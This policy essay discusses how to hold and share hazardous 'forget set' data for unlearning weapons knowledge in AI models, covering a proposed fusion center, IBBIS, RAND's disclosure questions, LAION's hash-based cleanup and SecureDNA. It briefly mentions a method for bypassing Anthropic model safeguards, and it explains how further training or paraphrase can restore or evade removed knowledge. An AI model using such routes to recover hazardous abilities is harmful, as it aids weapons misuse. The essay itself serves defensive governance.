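The nuclear classifier took one company and one agency more than a year to develop. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent body for such exchanges, an AI Threat Fusion Center. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wrote it after a dispute between Anthropic and the government had damaged trust on both sides. On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, because of a method for bypassing those safeguards. Anthropic considered the method narrow. Access returned on 30 June. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along.

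The government would use the center to give companies intelligence about real threats, which they could use to design classifiers and other protections. Companies would tell the center about suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and outputs, and worrying abilities in their models, but would not share identifiable user records or proprietary information. The center would also test models in classified facilities and assess the hazards of releasing dual-use data.

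That last task matters most for unlearning data. WMDP's developers had to rely on their own experts and lawyers, who may not have known what intelligence agencies knew. With a fusion center, developers of the next dataset could ask before publication whether it contained anything that only people with clearance would recognise as dangerous. Even a refusal without explanation would tell them which file was sensitive, but publishing the file would reveal more. Hersman does not propose that the center hold or distribute forget sets, though it would be an obvious candidate.

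Few company employees could use secret weapons knowledge directly. Hersman expects clearances to remain slow and limited to US citizens, so a small core of cleared experts would do most of the work, and some others would receive single briefings. Everyone else would get reports written at a lower classification. The NNSA's list of indicators was this kind of product. It worked for a classifier, but an engineer given a list without the reasons behind it will struggle to tell a false alarm from a real one or to extend the list to a new case.

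A laboratory that passes on a dangerous finding can face civil or criminal penalties under export-control law, so keeping quiet is often safer. Competitors that pool information also risk breaking antitrust law. Hersman suggests legal protection for companies that share information in good faith, which may require legislation, and strict barriers to stop regulators and police from using that information against the companies. Companies may doubt those barriers after June, when the government withdrew two models over a security concern. Unless the protection were in law, any company would find it hard to report an alarming result to officials with that power.

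The June 2026 memorandum creates an opportunity to pursue the idea. In it, the White House gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, which may include sharing threat intelligence and testing models together, but did not order a permanent center. Hersman would begin with biology, where people broadly agree about the danger but have no established channel for sharing secrets about it.

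### A framework that only some companies have seen

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up something closer to a secret test for cyberattacks. It tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

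This could help a developer that had removed hacking knowledge, because the developer cannot train on questions it has never seen. But the order does not cover biological or nuclear knowledge, and it provides no data for unlearning. It also sets up a clearinghouse through which government and industry can find software flaws and distribute repairs. Secrecy is easier to manage for software flaws, because a flaw loses much of its danger once most users have installed the repair. No such repair exists for a weapon design, so its holder has to protect it indefinitely.

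The administration finished the framework in August and has kept it from the public. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. In September, the administration reached an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for key documents, but it later declined to hand them over, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

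Secret rules are much harder to justify than secret test questions, which would spoil the test and might help an attacker if published. The nuclear system protects far more dangerous information, yet anyone can read its definitions, its criteria and its procedures for challenging a decision. The department must also review its classification guides at least every five years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept powerful AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". A government that certified the removal of weapons knowledge could meet part of this demand by publishing its method, the number of questions, the margin of error and the names of the models tested.

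### Who is left out

Open-weight developers most need help with removal, because they cannot rely on a classifier such as Anthropic's after release, but they are the least likely to get that help from this system. According to Nolan, the framework reportedly covers only closed models, and open-weight models appear to fall outside it. The exclusion spares open-weight developers some work, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

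Foreign developers would have a harder time getting this knowledge. The US government will not give weapons secrets to Moonshot AI or Alibaba, and nonproliferation law would forbid it. Hersman suggests the center could work with Britain and later other close allies, but points out that most countries know far less about these threats than the United States and Britain do. A Chinese company could turn to its own government, but the Chinese and US governments might not choose the same knowledge to remove.

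Public proxy data could reach these developers without any clearance. If the NNSA reviewed a modest set of open documents and agreed to its release, anyone could use it, including companies the agency would never brief. Removal based on this set would be imprecise, so models would lose some useful nuclear science along with the hazardous knowledge. The set would still help open-weight models more than a better dataset that their developers cannot see.

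### The state's influence over what models know

A government that holds the forget set also decides what belongs in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The order disclaims licensing, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's models came only ten days later. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on AI oversight, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public.

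Access to secrets doesn't guarantee good judgement. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models. They argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders needed them. The government may have known something they did not, but outsiders could not tell without seeing its evidence.

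An official could have embarrassing material, such as evidence of an accident at a weapons plant, removed from a model along with the dangerous material. This problem is worse with removal than with detection. When a classifier blocks a question about reactors, the user usually notices and can complain. A model that has lost the subject may instead give a vague or wrong answer, and the user has no reason to suspect that anyone chose to remove the information.

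The nuclear rule guards against this kind of abuse. It bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. It also bars them from using classification to withhold information that bears solely on the environment or on public health and safety. A government forget set should come with the same prohibitions, a public list of the subjects it covers, and a way for scientists to challenge an entry. The list could be as general as the one in the nuclear rule, which names whole areas of weapons work without revealing how any of it is done.

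## A nonprofit custodian: IBBIS and the Paraphrase Project data

A nonprofit custodian has no power to classify information and no AI model to sell, so it avoids some of the conflicts of interest that governments and developers face. The clearest working example is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, though it holds biological data rather than a forget set. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in October 2025, reports that Microsoft and its partners found and repaired a gap in the screening of DNA orders. They judged part of the data and code too risky to post, and IBBIS now holds that part and decides who may have it.

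Microsoft calls the work the Paraphrase Project. IBBIS was new when it took on the data. According to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, it launched in February 2024 to house a shared screening tool for companies that make DNA to order and to support other work on biotechnology governance. These companies check their customers as well as their orders, which is good preparation for judging people who ask for hazardous data.

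### How a scientist gets the data

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, explained in a Microsoft Research podcast how the team sorted its material. They asked what each item would add to what an attacker could already do with free tools, which allowed them to publish more of the material. They divided the rest into three tiers. The first holds the protein sequences the team generated, which would save an attacker the work of generating them. The second adds a record of which sequences the screening software flagged. The third holds the code.

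Alexanian thought the second tier would help an attacker quite a bit more than the first, although it adds only a yes or no for each sequence, much like an expert's label on a nuclear text.

The company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, who co-led the project, outlines the application process in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

1. The applicant gives IBBIS their identity, their affiliation and the intended use.
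2. A committee of biosecurity experts checks that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. If the committee approves, the applicant signs a usage agreement tailored to the request, which includes non-disclosure terms.
4. IBBIS then releases the material.

IBBIS based its checks on those that DNA companies already run on their customers. Alexanian described the approach as "not of what gets you in but what gets you out", meaning that most applicants should succeed unless the committee finds a reason to refuse. Applicants need a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the data. Anyone IBBIS rejects gets a list of the reasons and can contest them. This process is stricter than SecureBio's form for the WMDP biology papers but much less strict than a security clearance.

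A presumption of approval makes sense if malicious applicants are rare. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer that took part in the project, said the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. If IBBIS's applicants are similar, nearly everyone it turns away will be honest. But a file about weaknesses in screening might attract a higher proportion of malicious people than a DNA supplier does.

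Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the material in perpetuity. Horvitz modeled the arrangement on the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford, whose endowment is meant to last as long as the university. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the amount. If a fund pays out 4% a year, every $100,000 of annual costs requires an endowment of $2.5 million.

The arrangement also lets IBBIS declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. Horvitz gives no test for when a risk has subsided, and the evidence so far is mixed. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments with harmless stand-in proteins, that current design tools could not yet reliably do what the project had warned about.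 But WBHM reported that the repaired software still missed a small fraction of the test sequences, and design tools are improving.

Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published figures on requests, approvals or waiting times, although annual totals would reveal nothing hazardous. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether most honest applicants succeed, as Alexanian hopes, or how many give up while they wait.

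IBBIS is also less independent than a custodian could be. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists Alexanian among the contributors, and she also helped write *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from largely the same team. People who worked on the data understand its dangers better than outsiders do. But IBBIS may have to judge a request from a critic who wants to show that the study was wrong, and Microsoft, the company behind the study, pays for the programme. Microsoft has not explained who sits on the committee or how it reaches decisions. A committee in which most members had no part in the research would answer most of this objection.

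### The journal's part

*Science* helped bring the scheme about by insisting on more detail. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reported that the journal rejected the first submission because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. On the podcast, Horvitz recalled that the peer reviewers wanted some of the sensitive details the team had withheld. The team then proposed permanent controlled access, refined the plan with IBBIS, and persuaded the journal to accept it. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

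The usual alternative is to keep the data entirely private. A few years earlier, a team that had used AI to design possible nerve agents published a warning but withheld the chemical structures. Withholding data protects it but also prevents outsiders from checking it.

The reviewers' pressure probably made the Paraphrase paper more useful. Alexanian said that the published version restored a lot of information missing from the December 2024 preprint. Scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design told her that even the preprint was more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity, many of which contained little data.

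Bruce Wittmann, the Microsoft scientist who led the technical work, said that the major screening systems had a first repair within two weeks and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what to publish and how. The delay did little harm because the team had told DNA companies about the repair privately in 2024. Sharing a forget set privately would not provide most of its benefit, since small developers and outside researchers would have nothing to work with until it was released.

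A journal can impose conditions only on people who want to publish in it. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison noted at a US National Academies workshop that many developers of biological AI tools ignore journals and post their work on their own websites (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). Unlearning researchers mostly publish at machine-learning conferences and share data through Hugging Face. A conference could do as *Science* did and accept a paper whose forget set is held by a custodian, as long as reviewers and later researchers can apply for access.

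### Why the experts disagreed

Much of the delay came from contradictory advice. Early on, a White House biosecurity official told the team they probably should not distribute their first paper. The team later consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full disclosure so that others could reproduce the work and build better defences, while some thought the possible consequences were too severe for anyone to share such information at all.

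Diggans told the workshop that reviewers' opinions varied with their tolerance for risk. He added that the most cautious reviewers can gain outsized influence, because a team may keep removing information until all of them are satisfied.

This can happen even when all the reviewers are reasonable. Suppose ten people review a passage and each has a 10% chance of objecting to it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is 65%. Consulting more people leads to more secrecy unless someone has the authority to overrule an objection. The WMDP consortium also let a single expert remove a question, but it had thousands of other questions. A paper may have only one description of its method, and cutting that can make the study impossible to check.

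Experiments cannot easily settle these disputes because, as Diggans pointed out, nobody can make the proteins in a laboratory to see whether they would be good weapons. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that treaties against biological weapons might forbid such work. Diggans wanted reviewers to have a shared vocabulary and formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard.

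By contrast, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that makes AI models of proteins, reported at the same workshop that the experts who reviewed his company's model had agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be partly because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones. That is sensible advice for a routine release, but it may produce agreement by leaving out the rare catastrophes that people disagree about most, which are the main reason for having a custodian for weapons knowledge.

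Outside scientists have mostly welcomed the project, but few have examined the access scheme. Casadevall reacted favourably, and David Relman of Stanford University called the work laudable but worried about how fast the wider problem is growing. Both mainly discussed the flaw and its repair. The three British scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes* did not mention the scheme.

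The workshop, held before the paper came out, produced more relevant criticism. Participants asked who would define a legitimate user and who would maintain the infrastructure. Gitter argued that science should be open unless there is a very specific need for control, and that researchers should consider the risks long before they have something to release. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design access rules. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, warned that tiered access would cost more than academics or small start-ups could pay, and saw an important role for government funders.

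### RAND's questions for deciding on disclosure

A fixed set of questions could make the outcome depend less on which experts a team consults. RAND researchers offer 26 such questions, on two forms, in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. A project's researchers complete the first form, which has ten questions, before they submit a proposal. They state whether the project could discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one or amplify an existing one. If so, they describe who could exploit the information, how severe the harm might be and what benefits would be lost by restricting it.

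The second form has 16 questions and is due within eight weeks of the start, or by the midpoint of a short project. The researchers use it to score the likelihood and consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. They fill out both forms again before publication, in case the work has produced something unexpected. RAND estimates that the first form takes under half an hour and the second about an hour.

The scores place the project in one of four groups.

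| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls in the intermediate group. The Paraphrase team combined the middle two actions by publishing the paper and restricting part of the data. RAND does not set out a process for checking who needs to know, and it reports one expert's warning that information is very hard to control once a government has it. IBBIS's committee and agreements provide such a process, but they cannot fully solve the problem of control.

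RAND's framework also does not give every reviewer a veto. An organisation's leaders make the decision, and in difficult cases they can convene a review board with outside experts. But the researchers score their own work, and both they and their leaders may want to publish it, which could bias decisions towards openness.

The scoring is least reliable for rare disasters. Chances of one in 10,000 and one in 100 can get the same likelihood score, although the expected harm differs by a factor of 100. RAND acknowledges this and recommends judging unlikely but severe events more carefully, possibly with direct calculations. A forget set on pandemic pathogens would probably belong in that category, so its makers should not rely on the grid.

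The most important word on the first form for a forget set is "amplify". A corpus of published papers contains no new facts, so makers who thought only about discoveries could answer "no" and skip the remaining questions about risk. Completing the form early would also help. WMDP's project description left out storage and vetting, and the form would have prompted the dataset's makers to consider both before anyone collected a text.

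### From checking a result to training a model

IBBIS's scheme would suit many unlearning researchers with little change. Someone checking a published result needs the forget set for one project and can explain why. They may need only a small sample, since Pal and colleagues got good results with 30 papers. A developer, however, has to train on the data, often for each new model, and may need it on a large computing cluster that many employees can use.

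Sorting the material into tiers would still work. A custodian could publish a general description of the forget set, ask requesters a few questions before sharing papers that are already public, and apply much stricter checks to newly written summaries of hazardous facts. It could withhold the test questions and run the tests itself. As with the Paraphrase data, it would have to consider what items reveal together. An attacker could use a record of which texts restore removed knowledge fastest to decide where to start, even if the record contained no biology.

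IBBIS's checks on identity carry over to forget sets more easily than its checks on need. IBBIS can judge a researcher's need by comparing the proposed study with the data requested, but nearly every developer will give the same reason for wanting a forget set. The committee would learn more by asking which model the developer plans to treat, whether the developer will release the model's parameters, who can open the files and how the developer protects its computers. It would also need a fair way to assess start-ups and volunteer groups, since many small open-weight developers have no well-known institution behind them.

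Non-disclosure terms written for scientists would stop a developer from passing on the texts, but they would not address the word lists, classifiers and treated models that training also produces. A classifier may retain some information from the texts, but an open-weight developer could not release its model if the agreement treated every product of the data as confidential. The agreement has to specify which products the developer may publish and which need the custodian's approval. Enforcement would also be harder, since a small nonprofit may struggle to take a large foreign company to court, and winning would not make leaked data secret again.

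An identity check at the start also cannot show the custodian how the data is used later. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes controls on biological AI tools modelled on banks' defences against money laundering. Banks verify customers when they open an account and then watch for suspicious transactions. The paper argues that an identity check alone cannot detect gradual misuse, and that monitoring can show who was responsible only if users' identities have been verified. The operator of an online tool can both verify and monitor its users, but a custodian that sends out files cannot see what recipients do with them. To monitor use, it would have to make developers work inside a secure computing facility, which is difficult when they are training a large model.

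IBBIS already takes part in one programme built for repeated use. According to CAISI, which is part of NIST, NIST began monthly tests of DNA screening in August 2025. NIST supplies a set of 1,000 sequences to IBBIS and two other organisations. DNA companies can obtain the set, mark each sequence to flag or pass, and submit their answers for scoring. They should flag 200 of the sequences and pass another 200, while the remaining 600 are not scored. NIST receives anonymised results. By July 2026 the median company caught about 97% of the sequences it should have flagged, above the pass mark of 95%.

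A forget-set custodian could adopt this routine by approving a developer for a year instead of reviewing every request, requiring a short report on each training run, and testing the treated model on private questions. This would also give the custodian evidence that the developer was using the data for its stated purpose. The comparison is limited because NIST's set is for testing and goes to companies whose business already involves recognising dangerous sequences.

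Declassification would work less well for forget sets. Repairing screening software makes data about its old weaknesses less useful, but no similar fix exists for weapons knowledge. A custodian could still lift restrictions on a forget set once any freely available model could write an equally good one, since secrecy would then protect very little. It might need to tighten them if better removal methods made the forget set more useful to attackers. Tighter rules would not affect copies that developers already had, so a custodian should be slower to release a forget set than data that will become less useful over time.

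An endowment would still be a good way to pay for storage and review, but experts also need to revise a forget set as new threats appear. Diggans wanted to repeat the Paraphrase study every six months because the design tools it used were already two years old, and a forget set could become outdated just as quickly. Fees from developers could cover the extra cost, though a custodian that depended on them would find it harder to refuse a large customer. Funding from several companies and governments would be safer, provided they had no say over individual requests.

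IBBIS is a plausible custodian for a biology forget set. Alexanian said on the podcast that IBBIS was already talking to other holders of potentially hazardous AI and biology data about similar arrangements. It would be a poor choice for cybersecurity or chemistry data, because its experience with DNA customers would help little in judging the data or the people requesting it.

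## Checking data against a list that someone else holds

A custodian can sometimes keep a hazardous file and share only its fingerprint, or hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct a picture or document from it. People who have a list of hashes can therefore find and delete matching items without holding the originals. One system that removes child abuse images from AI training data and another that screens orders for synthetic DNA already work on this principle, but neither handles forget sets.

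### How LAION cleaned its image dataset

LAION-5B, a dataset that the nonprofit LAION published for AI research, had more than 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a caption with a link to an image on the public web. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, counted 1,008 live links to confirmed or likely abuse images.

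LAION (2023) pointed out that the dataset contained only links. But anyone training a model had to download the pictures. Thiel told the news site 404 Media, in an article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, that people who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary precautions. LAION withdrew the dataset at once. According to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*, the Observatory advised anyone who had built a training set from the dataset to delete that training set or clean it with intermediaries' help.

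LAION chose to clean its own dataset, and LAION (2024) describes how. It obtained hashes of such images from Thiel and from two child-protection bodies that collect evidence of them, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P). LAION already had hashes of the images in its dataset, which it had calculated in early 2023 to stop anyone from replacing the linked images with false ones. It only had to compare the two sets, so its staff never opened a suspect link.

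| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Links removed | | 2,236 |

The matches add up to 2,861, more than the 2,236 links removed, so the lists evidently overlap. C3P and the IWF together account for at most 1,147 of the removed links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list. One likely reason is that LAION used exact hashes, which change completely when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Thiel had studied this dataset and could supply hashes of the files in it, while the larger lists may have held hashes of other copies.

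LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to abuse images because many of the links were probably dead, but that limit covers only images its partners had already recorded. Britain's police database of known abuse images has the same limitation. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says border officers can check a phone against the database in about 15 seconds without seeing any pictures, but the scan misses new images that nobody has added yet.

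LAION therefore added a second step, which removed entries if the image scored above 0.95 on an estimate of how likely it was to be unsafe and the text contained suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million entries, or roughly 29,000 for every link that matched a hash. For a stricter version of the dataset, which also leaves out most pornography, LAION removed 176 million. It published both versions in August 2024, eight months after the withdrawal, and put the new total at 5,526,641,167 entries. That is over 300 million fewer than the original, and LAION does not explain the rest of the drop.

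The large second cut also made it safer to repair old copies. People who still have LAION-5B can compare it with the new version and delete every link that the new version lacks. The 2,236 links to suspected abuse images are mixed in with millions of other removed links. If LAION had removed only those 2,236, the same comparison would have produced a list of them.

### Why possession is a crime, and who may test

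In Britain it is a crime to make, possess or share an abuse image, even one made by AI. The factsheet describes harms that do not depend on what a particular owner intends. Offenders use existing images to generate new ones, which victimises the children in them again. They also trade new images for entry to private forums, which can encourage further abuse, and use AI-generated images to groom and blackmail children. By contrast, a copy of a virology paper harms no one until somebody misuses it, and scientists need to read it. A general ban on possession would therefore be much harder to justify for most texts in a biology forget set.

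The ban on abuse images also restricted people trying to prevent abuse. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, explained in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies could not test whether their models would produce such images without breaking the law or running a serious legal risk. If a safeguard failed during a test, the model would create an illegal image.

Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has let ministers make regulations giving approved testers a defence against a list of offences, including possession. The regulations can set conditions, charge fees and impose fines on testers who break the rules, and ministers can withdraw an approval. Parliament has to approve the regulations first, and ministers do not appear to have made any yet, so AI companies seem to be in much the same legal position as before.

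Even when the defence becomes available, it may be too narrow for unlearning. The Act defines the permitted activity as testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or was made or adapted to do so, and activities connected to that testing. It does not mention training. A company that wanted to keep abuse images as a forget set, or use them to train a filter, would probably need a different exemption. This makes the hash lists more valuable, because developers can use them to remove material they cannot legally hold.

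### Comparing two secrets

LAION could use its partners' hashes directly because an image file is too large for anyone to guess. A list of hashes of short DNA sequences would be easier to decode, because someone could hash a huge number of possible sequences and see which ones matched. Companies that make DNA to order also have customers who want to keep their designs private. SecureDNA, a free screening system that its foundation launched in late 2022, is meant to protect both the order and the list. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

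1. The DNA maker's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, called windows. Some are 30 letters long and others 42.
2. It disguises each window with a random number and sends the result to a group of computers called keyservers.
3. The keyservers combine the disguised window with a secret key and send it back.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a hash that depends on both the window and the key.
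5. It sends the hash to a database of hazards hashed with the same key, and the database returns a decision to accept, flag or refuse the order.

Ordinary multiplication gives a rough idea of the disguise. Suppose the window is the number 5, the random number is 3 and the key is 7. The software sends 5 × 3 = 15, and the keyservers return 15 × 7 = 105. The software divides by 3 and gets 35, which is 5 × 7. The keyservers receive only 15, and the database receives only 35. In this example the software could work out the key by dividing 105 by 15, so the real system uses an operation that nobody can practically reverse.

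The key is split among several keyservers. In one arrangement that Baum and colleagues describe, five servers each hold a share and any three can do the calculation together, so a thief would have to break into three of them before the shares next change. The keyservers also limit how many windows they will process, because someone who could submit unlimited guesses would eventually discover the list. The secrecy is incomplete, because the DNA maker learns whether an order contains a hazard, and the database operator can see the order's length and which hashed entries it matches.

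Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies had already made. It found no match in 96% of the sequences and would have refused about 0.4%. Every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. Laboratories with permission to work on a dangerous organism can still receive the DNA by submitting an electronic exemption signed by their biosafety officer.

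### Who keeps the hazard list

SecureDNA's designers wanted nobody to know the full list. Scientists who discovered a new threat would be able to add it without revealing it to the database operator or, optionally, to each other. In practice, control is more centralized. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes a curator who fills in the unhashed list. The SecureDNA Foundation, based in Switzerland, generates the key and issues the certificates that the rest of the system relies on.

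The curator starts from public sources. The list covers toxins and pathogens under American, European, Chinese and other export controls, and every virus known to spread between people or make them ill. The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that it considered the list's secrecy less important than they did, partly because all the entries in 2024 were publicly known hazards. Secrecy matters more for newly discovered threats, and for the choice of which altered versions of a sequence to include.

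Sherman and colleagues also found that part of the system did not properly check who was connecting to it, which in some circumstances could have let an attacker bypass the query limit. The foundation has since fixed this. The cryptography was sound, but protecting the list also depended on ordinary engineering and on monitoring that the foundation had not described publicly. An AI custodian that adopted the method would need similar outside reviews.

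A hazard list is also useful only if people check against it. A new US policy requires DNA screening for federally funded science, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to cover other buyers. Similarly, a shared list for AI training data would help developers who want clean data but would not make other developers check theirs.

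### Why prose escapes the list

Exact matching suits DNA because a sequence is written in only four letters, and a computer can list many of its dangerous variants in advance. Suppose the list contains GATTACA, a harmless stand-in for a hazardous sequence. An order for TTGATTACAGG contains five seven-letter windows, and the third matches. Changing one letter would avoid the match, but each of the seven positions has three alternatives, so the list needs only 21 more entries to cover every single-letter change. A real 42-letter window needs 126, and SecureDNA includes all of them for some hazards. It also deletes windows that occur in harmless genes, which keeps false alarms low.

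Now suppose the list contains the sentence "The spare key is under the blue pot."

| Text in the training data | Gives away the hiding place? | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|
| "The spare key is under the blue pot." | Yes | Yes |
| "Look beneath the blue pot for the other key." | Yes | No |
| "The spare key is under the pot by the door." In another document: "The pot by the door is blue." | Yes, together | No |

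There are too many variants to list in advance. If each word in a 20-word sentence had three acceptable options, including the original, the sentence would have about 3.5 billion versions, even without changing the word order. Matching shorter phrases does not help much. Searching for "the blue pot" would find the paraphrase in the second row, but also every gardening article that contained that phrase.

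DNA screening has begun to face a similar problem, because AI tools can redesign a protein with a different sequence that may still have the same function. Wittmann and colleagues found in 2026 that updated screening programs could still detect many of these redesigns, even from short fragments, but they warned that the field urgently needs other approaches. The problem is worse for prose, since anyone can paraphrase a paragraph and check that it still makes sense.

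### What matching could do for AI training data

Matching would work best for keeping known documents out of a training set. A custodian could hash its restricted texts, and developers could check their data against the hashes for leaked copies before training. The WMDP consortium could do this for its 122 private biology questions, so that a leak would not spoil the test unnoticed. Developers could also pool their lists of rejected documents without exchanging the documents. They would first have to agree on how to strip out formatting, since even an extra space changes a hash.

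An ordinary hash list would be risky if it covered public papers. Anyone could hash every paper in PubMed, look for matches, and recover the reading list that the custodian wanted to protect. A secret key and a limit on queries, as in SecureDNA, would make this harder. But a developer has to check an enormous amount of text, and a limit high enough for a training set would also let an attacker test a large library. The custodian would have to verify who was using the service as well as how much they used it.

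A match can also reveal sensitive information to the developer. LAION never had to look at the images it removed, but a developer who finds a match can usually read the matching text. This would be a serious problem for a government that wanted to remove leaked nuclear secrets, because each match could confirm that a document was genuine. The custodian could hide the real entries among hashes of harmless documents, much as LAION's second cut hid the suspect links. Developers would lose some good text, but the loss would matter little because they have billions of documents to train on.

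Matching can help with filtering, but it cannot replace a forget set, because a hash contains nothing to train on.

Developers would still need a classifier, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, for paraphrases, translations and anything written after the list was made. Online safety rules are also moving beyond lists of known material. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Britain's regulator, Ofcom, will require large platforms to detect abuse images that nobody has seen or fingerprinted before, if users share them publicly. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

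A custodian could train the classifier on texts that only the custodian may hold and then give the classifier to developers, at some risk of exposing the texts. Running the hash check first would catch exact copies with little computation and almost no false alarms. Neither step would catch two documents that are harmless separately but dangerous together, so developers would have to test the trained AI model for hazardous knowledge gained by combining documents.

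## Biosecurity Data Levels: a proposal to restrict new pathogen data

Hash lists and classifiers help developers keep hazardous material out of their own training sets, but anyone else can still find that material and train on it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling some pathogen data before anyone publishes it. The paper sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to how much each kind could add to an AI model's dangerous abilities, and calls for legal restrictions on the higher levels. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presents the idea in *Science*.

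The proposal covers the data that biological AI models learn from, such as genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, but not the texts in a forget set. It matters for unlearning because anyone restoring an ability that a developer removed needs data.

*Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) traces the idea to a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed in 1975 on precautions for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers at the meeting endorsed data controls to keep AI from helping to develop biological weapons.

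### What a model loses without virus data

Biological models work much like large language models, with the letters of a protein or DNA sequence in place of words. A model that learns to predict missing letters also learns which sequences are likely to work in nature, so scientists can use it to estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein. Someone could use the same ability to look for a more dangerous virus.

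The makers of two prominent models left out virus data to reduce this risk. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. This made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse with other proteins. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, excluding the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi). It did poorly on tasks involving human viruses.

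Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the model got better at predicting human virus sequences held back from training and at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. This shows that the missing data adds ability, but nobody had a version of Evo 2 trained on all the data to compare against, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the training restored.

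Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues filled this gap in October 2026 with *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without virus data. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

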